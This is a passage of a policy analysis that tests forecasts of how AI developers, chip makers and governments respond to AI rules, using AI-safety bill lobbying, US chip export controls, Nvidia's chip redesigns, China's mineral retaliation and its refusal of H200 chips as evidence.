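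Developers put considerable effort into changing rules before they take effect, but all these forecasts treat the rule or promise as fixed. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed it and argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers accepted several of these amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

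SB 53, the successor to California's SB 1047, became law in 2025 with Anthropic's support. It is much less demanding than SB 1047 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Williams and Freund note that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Anthropic's 2023 policy was one of these frameworks, so it helped shape laws that later applied to the company.

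In July 2025, the heads of leading European companies called for a two-year halt to the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). The code went ahead, but its text had changed by the time Google was deciding whether to sign. Google had criticised an earlier version and said that the final one came "closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals" (Kroet, 2025).

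A model in which a developer can only comply or violate can't predict lobbying. Suppose a proposed rule would cost a developer 80 million euros and has a 60 percent chance of passing. If a lobbying campaign costs 5 million and lowers that chance to 50 percent, it saves 8 million on average, so a payoff-maximising developer lobbies, even if it intends to comply should the rule pass. A campaign that instead halved the cost of complying would save 24 million on average, which may be why companies often ask for amendments rather than rejection.

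A developer can also gain from supporting a rule that costs its rivals more. If it already does most of what the rule requires, compliance might cost it $10 million and its rival $60 million. This could explain Anthropic's support for SB 53, but so could sincere concern about catastrophes or a desire for rules that bind everyone, which the race models predict. A forecaster could test these explanations by watching how Anthropic responds to a safety rule that would cost it more than its rivals.

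Developers' record is fairly useful for predicting who will lobby for what, but their general statements about regulation are a poor guide. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that the government should license powerful models. The following year OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, even though the bill did not require a licence.

Lobbying also distorts the record of compliance. Suppose lawmakers propose ten rules, and developers defeat or weaken the five most expensive. If developers then comply with everything that passes, their perfect record is almost no evidence of how they would respond to an expensive rule that passed intact. The longer developers have succeeded in shaping the rules, the less a regulator should rely on their compliance rate.

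Voluntary agreements may be another way for developers to influence rules, because a government that already has a promise may see less need for a law. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a legally unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The record of the 2023 promises suggests that the companies will publish evidence for roughly half of what they agreed to. Auditors could raise that share if the companies let them publish their findings.

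## How governments and chip makers have responded to compute controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules many times since. Each change altered what chip makers and governments stood to gain or lose, and some companies and officials published forecasts of the response in advance. The controls therefore provide a natural but rough test of such forecasts, because demand for AI chips was booming regardless and we can't observe what China would have done without the controls.

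### Chips designed to fit the limits

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), controlled a chip only if it met two thresholds. The chip had to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100 met both, with 600 gigabytes per second and 312 × 16 = 4,992.

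Officials had already restricted the A100 by letter in August 2022. Nvidia then warned investors that it could lose about $400 million of Chinese sales that quarter unless customers accepted other products or the company obtained licences. By November it was selling the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. Nvidia told investors that alternative products had largely made up for the lost sales. A forecast of the rule's effect would have been badly wrong if it had left out redesign.

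The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the limit on data exchange to prevent "technical workarounds". It kept the speed measure, now called total processing performance, and added performance density, which is that figure divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. Without the density limit, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Three chips with a performance of 1,600 each could replace one with a performance of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres, but their density would still be 6, so the new rule would control them too.

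| Total processing performance | Controls apply to data-centre chips with a density of |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any value |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Under 1,600 | None |

Nvidia responded with three more chips for China, whose specifications the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2023, a few weeks after the rule. The most powerful, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The official formula multiplies this figure, in trillions, by the bit length, which gives a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368. Dividing the score by the processor's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. These figures kept the H20 outside the controls. At 150 trillion operations per second, it would have scored 2,400 and needed a licence. It would also have needed one with the same performance on a processor of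 740 square millimetres or less.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Performance of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Performance of 1,600 |

Each chip is just below a different limit, which would be very unlikely if Nvidia had ignored the rule. If a chip's performance were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4,800, the chance of it falling within the 32 points below 2,400 would be less than 1 percent.

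Officials sometimes set a limit to fit an existing product, so a product just below a limit isn't always evidence that its maker designed it around the limit. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy for chips with a performance score below 21,000. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, but AMD had launched it in 2024, and the rule names it as an example of a chip that qualifies. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the product or the limit came first.

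To make the A800, Nvidia reduced how fast the chip exchanged data with other chips, which the 2022 rule limited, and kept the full processing speed. The H20 had only about 15 percent of the processing speed of Nvidia's H100, but it had more memory and exchanged data just as fast, because the 2023 rule no longer limited data exchange. Both times, Nvidia gave up little more than the rule in force required. Design documents showing that engineers had worked backwards from the limits would be conclusive. Without them, the best additional evidence would be whether other chip makers' products also cluster just below the limits, and whether they sell those products outside China.

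A company needs far less rationality than equilibrium models assume to design a chip that fits a published limit, because it can treat the rule as fixed. A more strategic company would also expect officials to tighten the rule, as they did in April 2025 by requiring an export licence for Nvidia's H20 and for chips with similar memory or data-exchange speeds. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell, but it may still have anticipated the restriction. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in that quarter alone before the licence requirement, so building the chip could have been worthwhile even if Nvidia expected to lose the market eventually.

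By 2026 officials were anticipating redesigns. The January rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Exporters must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before shipment.

### Stockpiles, diverted chips and domestic production

US officials expected Chinese buyers to stockpile before export controls took effect. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that delaying the 2022 controls by six months would have given buyers time to hoard manufacturing equipment and parts. The 2023 rule was due to take effect after 30 days, but within a week of announcing it, the government told Nvidia that the restrictions on its most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately.

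The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new controls. Buying ahead of a rule would be evidence that companies plan ahead, which the imitators in evolutionary models can't do. But companies elsewhere were also ordering more chips after the success of ChatGPT, and Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue more than tripled that fiscal year. To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to compare Chinese orders with those of similar companies that faced no controls.

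Smugglers brought restricted chips into China, but nobody knows how many. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion worth were smuggled in the three months after the H20 restriction of April 2025. Enforcement worked quite well if the true figure for 2024 was 10,000, but badly if it was 300,000. Forecasts that controls would cause some smuggling were correct, but these estimates are too uncertain to test a forecast of how much.

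Chip makers had long warned that China would replace American products with its own. In May 2023 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the Financial Times that China would build chips itself if it couldn't buy them. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress had passed on a similar forecast from a constituent. Both sources had an interest in looser rules, but they correctly predicted the direction of change. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that domestic chips had come to dominate the Chinese market by August 2026.

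It is unclear whether the controls caused China to make more of its own chips. China had made chip production a national goal in 2015, seven years before the first AI chip controls, so a forecaster who looked only at its industrial policy would also have expected production to grow. The controls probably sped up that growth by guaranteeing customers to Huawei and other Chinese designers, but they also slowed it by restricting the equipment needed to make advanced chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. A forecast that China would build its own chips would be right at either volume, but policymakers also need to know how many chips China will make and how soon.

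### Minerals as retaliation

China's first formal response to the 2022 controls was a complaint to the World Trade Organization that December. A forecaster who relied on that response would have missed the restrictions China placed from 2023 onward on exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths. China refines most of the world's supply of these materials, which manufacturers need for chips, magnets and weapons.

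| China's decision | What had just happened |
|---|---|
| July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | The Netherlands had announced controls on chip-making equipment days earlier |
| October 2023: licences for graphite | The second US chip rule, three days earlier |
| December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | US controls on advanced memory chips and equipment, one day earlier |
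| April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | New US tariffs, two days earlier |
| October 2025: much wider rare earth controls | A US rule extending sanctions to companies' subsidiaries, ten days earlier |

By the end of 2024, a forecaster could have made a good prediction without estimating China's payoffs, namely that China would respond to a major restriction within days by restricting a mineral. But officials can't write an export rule overnight, so China must have prepared some of these measures beforehand and kept them ready. That looks more like deliberate deterrence than an automatic reaction.

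A calculating government would retaliate if it expected retaliation to change its opponent's behaviour, and China's retaliation in 2025 seems to have changed American policy. American and European carmakers ran short of rare earth magnets after China's April controls. In July the United States said it would again license H20 exports, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a deal over magnets. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met that October, China suspended its newest rare earth controls for a year and the United States suspended its subsidiaries rule. China's past behaviour and its incentives therefore both predict retaliation, but only its incentives explain why it would suspend that retaliation in return for a concession.

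### The chips that China turned down

Most surprisingly, China discouraged chip sales that the United States had allowed. In the models of a race between two states, a state that wants to win should take all the computing power it can get. American officials and Nvidia seem to have expected similar behaviour from China. In July 2025, Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. In August, Nvidia said it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if geopolitical problems eased.

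Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20 chips. China's internet regulator had summoned the company over possible security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials had then urged companies to avoid the chip.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the total processing performance of the H20. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said within days that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted independence in semiconductors. The January rule nevertheless guarded against too much Chinese demand. Exporters had to certify that sales to China wouldn't delay American orders, and shipments to China couldn't exceed half of those to American customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security also predicted about 100 more licence applications a year, reasoning that exporters apply more often when they don't expect a refusal. This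 forecast is sensible about exporters but omits the Chinese government, which held sales back by refusing to approve large imports even though Chinese companies were interested.

By July the United States had licensed more buyers, but deliveries remained negligible, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). In August China began admitting small numbers case by case. James reports that each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

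Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping H200s or related chips to China, but didn't say why (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the previous quarter. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is about 96,000 chips, so those sales can't include most of the 600,000 in Hong Kong.

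None of this shows that China behaved irrationally. Suppose its government values a shipment of chips at 10 for the AI work they make possible. Importing them costs it 4, because domestic chip makers lose customers, and it would lose another 20 if its companies came to rely on Nvidia and the United States then cut off supplies. If *r* is the probability of a cut-off, importing is worthwhile when

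10 > 4 + 20*r*,

or when *r* is below 0.3. A government that thinks a cut-off has a 10 percent chance should import, and one that thinks it has a 50 percent chance should refuse. The United States had allowed, restricted and again allowed the H20 within two years, so a high estimate was reasonable. The forecast that China would buy whatever was allowed assumed, in effect, that only the 10 mattered.

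There was independent evidence that Beijing cared about these drawbacks before it refused the chips. Without such evidence, this defence would be too easy, because the forecaster could invent the drawbacks after seeing the refusal. China had spent heavily on its chip industry for a decade, and in 2023 it barred the American memory maker Micron from important infrastructure. In November 2025, before Trump approved the H200, Reuters reported that China had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. A forecaster could have used these decisions to estimate the payoffs, so the H200 episode is evidence against the assumed payoffs but hardly any evidence against the assumption that China acts rationally.

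A forecaster who used only the H20 record would also have expected few H200 imports. The H200 was a harder test of that forecast than another offer of the H20 would have been, because it is much faster, but the forecast still did well.

Part of the mistake was treating China as a single buyer. Republic World reports that Chinese companies faced growing demand for computing power, and buyers had already ordered the chips that piled up in Hong Kong. The forecast that Chinese companies would buy what they could was therefore fairly good as a forecast of the companies' behavior, but the government overruled them.

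China's motive is uncertain, and the possible motives lead to different forecasts. If Beijing mainly wants to protect domestic chip makers, it should admit fewer foreign chips as domestic ones improve. If it is holding out for a better offer, it should open the market when the United States approves Nvidia's newer chips. Serious fear of hidden security flaws seems a less likely motive, because Beijing has let several companies have 10,000 chips each.

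### Washington's reversals

American policy has been hard to forecast too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world and left only a small group of allies largely free to buy. Nvidia warned that the rule would weaken American competitiveness. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Nobody can check forecasts of how other countries would have responded, because the rule never took effect.

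A change of president could explain that reversal even if the government acts as one decision maker, since a new president may want different things. But the later reversals all happened under Trump, so a change of president can't explain them.

| Date | US decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First AI chip controls | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Density limit and more countries | Tighter |
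| December 2024 | Controls on advanced memory chips | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule not enforced | Looser |
| July 2025 | Licences promised for the H20 | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips through foreign data centres | Tighter |

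A useful baseline is that each decision will go in the same direction as the one before. It is right for six of the last eight decisions in the table, while "always tighter" is right for five. But these scores depend on which decisions the forecaster counts. If the list includes the subsidiaries rule of September 2025 and its suspension that November, both baselines are right six times out of ten. The first baseline also fails whenever policy changes direction, which is when a chip maker or a foreign government most needs a forecast.

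The unitary-actor model can explain some turning points in hindsight. A rational government might have restricted the H20, discovered how much its industries depended on Chinese magnets, and then eased the restriction in exchange for magnets. To predict this in April 2025, a forecaster would have needed to know that China would restrict rare earths that month and that the shortage would hurt those industries quickly enough to affect the government's decision.

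The November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced AI chips is harder to explain as the choice of one decision maker. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. The Bureau had previously advised that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill that would let it regulate such rentals, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to do so. Kessler, the Bureau's head, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to three unnamed sources in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

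This fits Allison's picture of policy as bargaining among officials. If those who favour sales control one decision and those who favour restrictions control the next, policy can swing back and forth without anyone changing their mind. A forecaster would therefore watch who is drafting a rule as well as what the country stands to gain. But outsiders often learn who drafted a rule only when it appears, and nobody has shown that this approach predicts the direction of chip policy better than the simple baselines.

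Companies also influence these decisions. Huang lobbied for months before the United States eased its H200 policy, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). He left Nvidia about a week before the November rule. National Law Review calls the rule "long-awaited", so officials must have started work on it well before he left. His departure might have affected when they released it, but the public evidence doesn't show that it did.

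### Renting chips abroad

The Bureau had noticed the gap three years before the November rule closed it. In October 2023 it cited reports that Chinese companies were using restricted chips in data centres outside China, and it asked cloud providers for comments on further rules. It had correctly identified the response to its controls, but the government did not act on it until 2026. A forecaster who assumed that officials close every gap they know about would have predicted the rule, but years too early.

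Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a Chinese-headquartered company with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. Companies can't avoid the rule by splitting the chips between sites that share the work. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers intermediaries that train or provide models for Chinese companies, and a supplier whose customer won't say whom it serves is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

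If chip makers and data centres respond as Nvidia did to earlier limits, some will offer Chinese customers packages of just under 12 million units. Researchers could look for contracts clustered just below that figure, but data centre contracts, unlike chip specifications, aren't published, so only regulators may be able to see the pattern. Existing arrangements have a 90-day transition period, and a rush to sign or expand contracts before it ends would be another sign of forward-looking behaviour.

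Forecasts of the rule's effect on Nvidia differ widely. The investment bank Jefferies expects it to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, while Kress expects no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting for chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress's forecast depends on demand continuing to exceed supply. For example, if Nvidia can make 10 million chips and has orders for 13 million, it will still sell 10 million if the rule cancels 2 million orders. Strong growth elsewhere could hide a large loss, so next year's revenue alone won't show which forecast was right, but the length of Nvidia's waiting list would help.

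China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures without naming any. China's record since 2023 suggests new mineral restrictions, probably soon after the rule. A forecast based on payoffs is less certain. Renewed restrictions would endanger the concessions China won in 2025, and its government may care less about losing access to chips abroad now that it is rejecting them at home.
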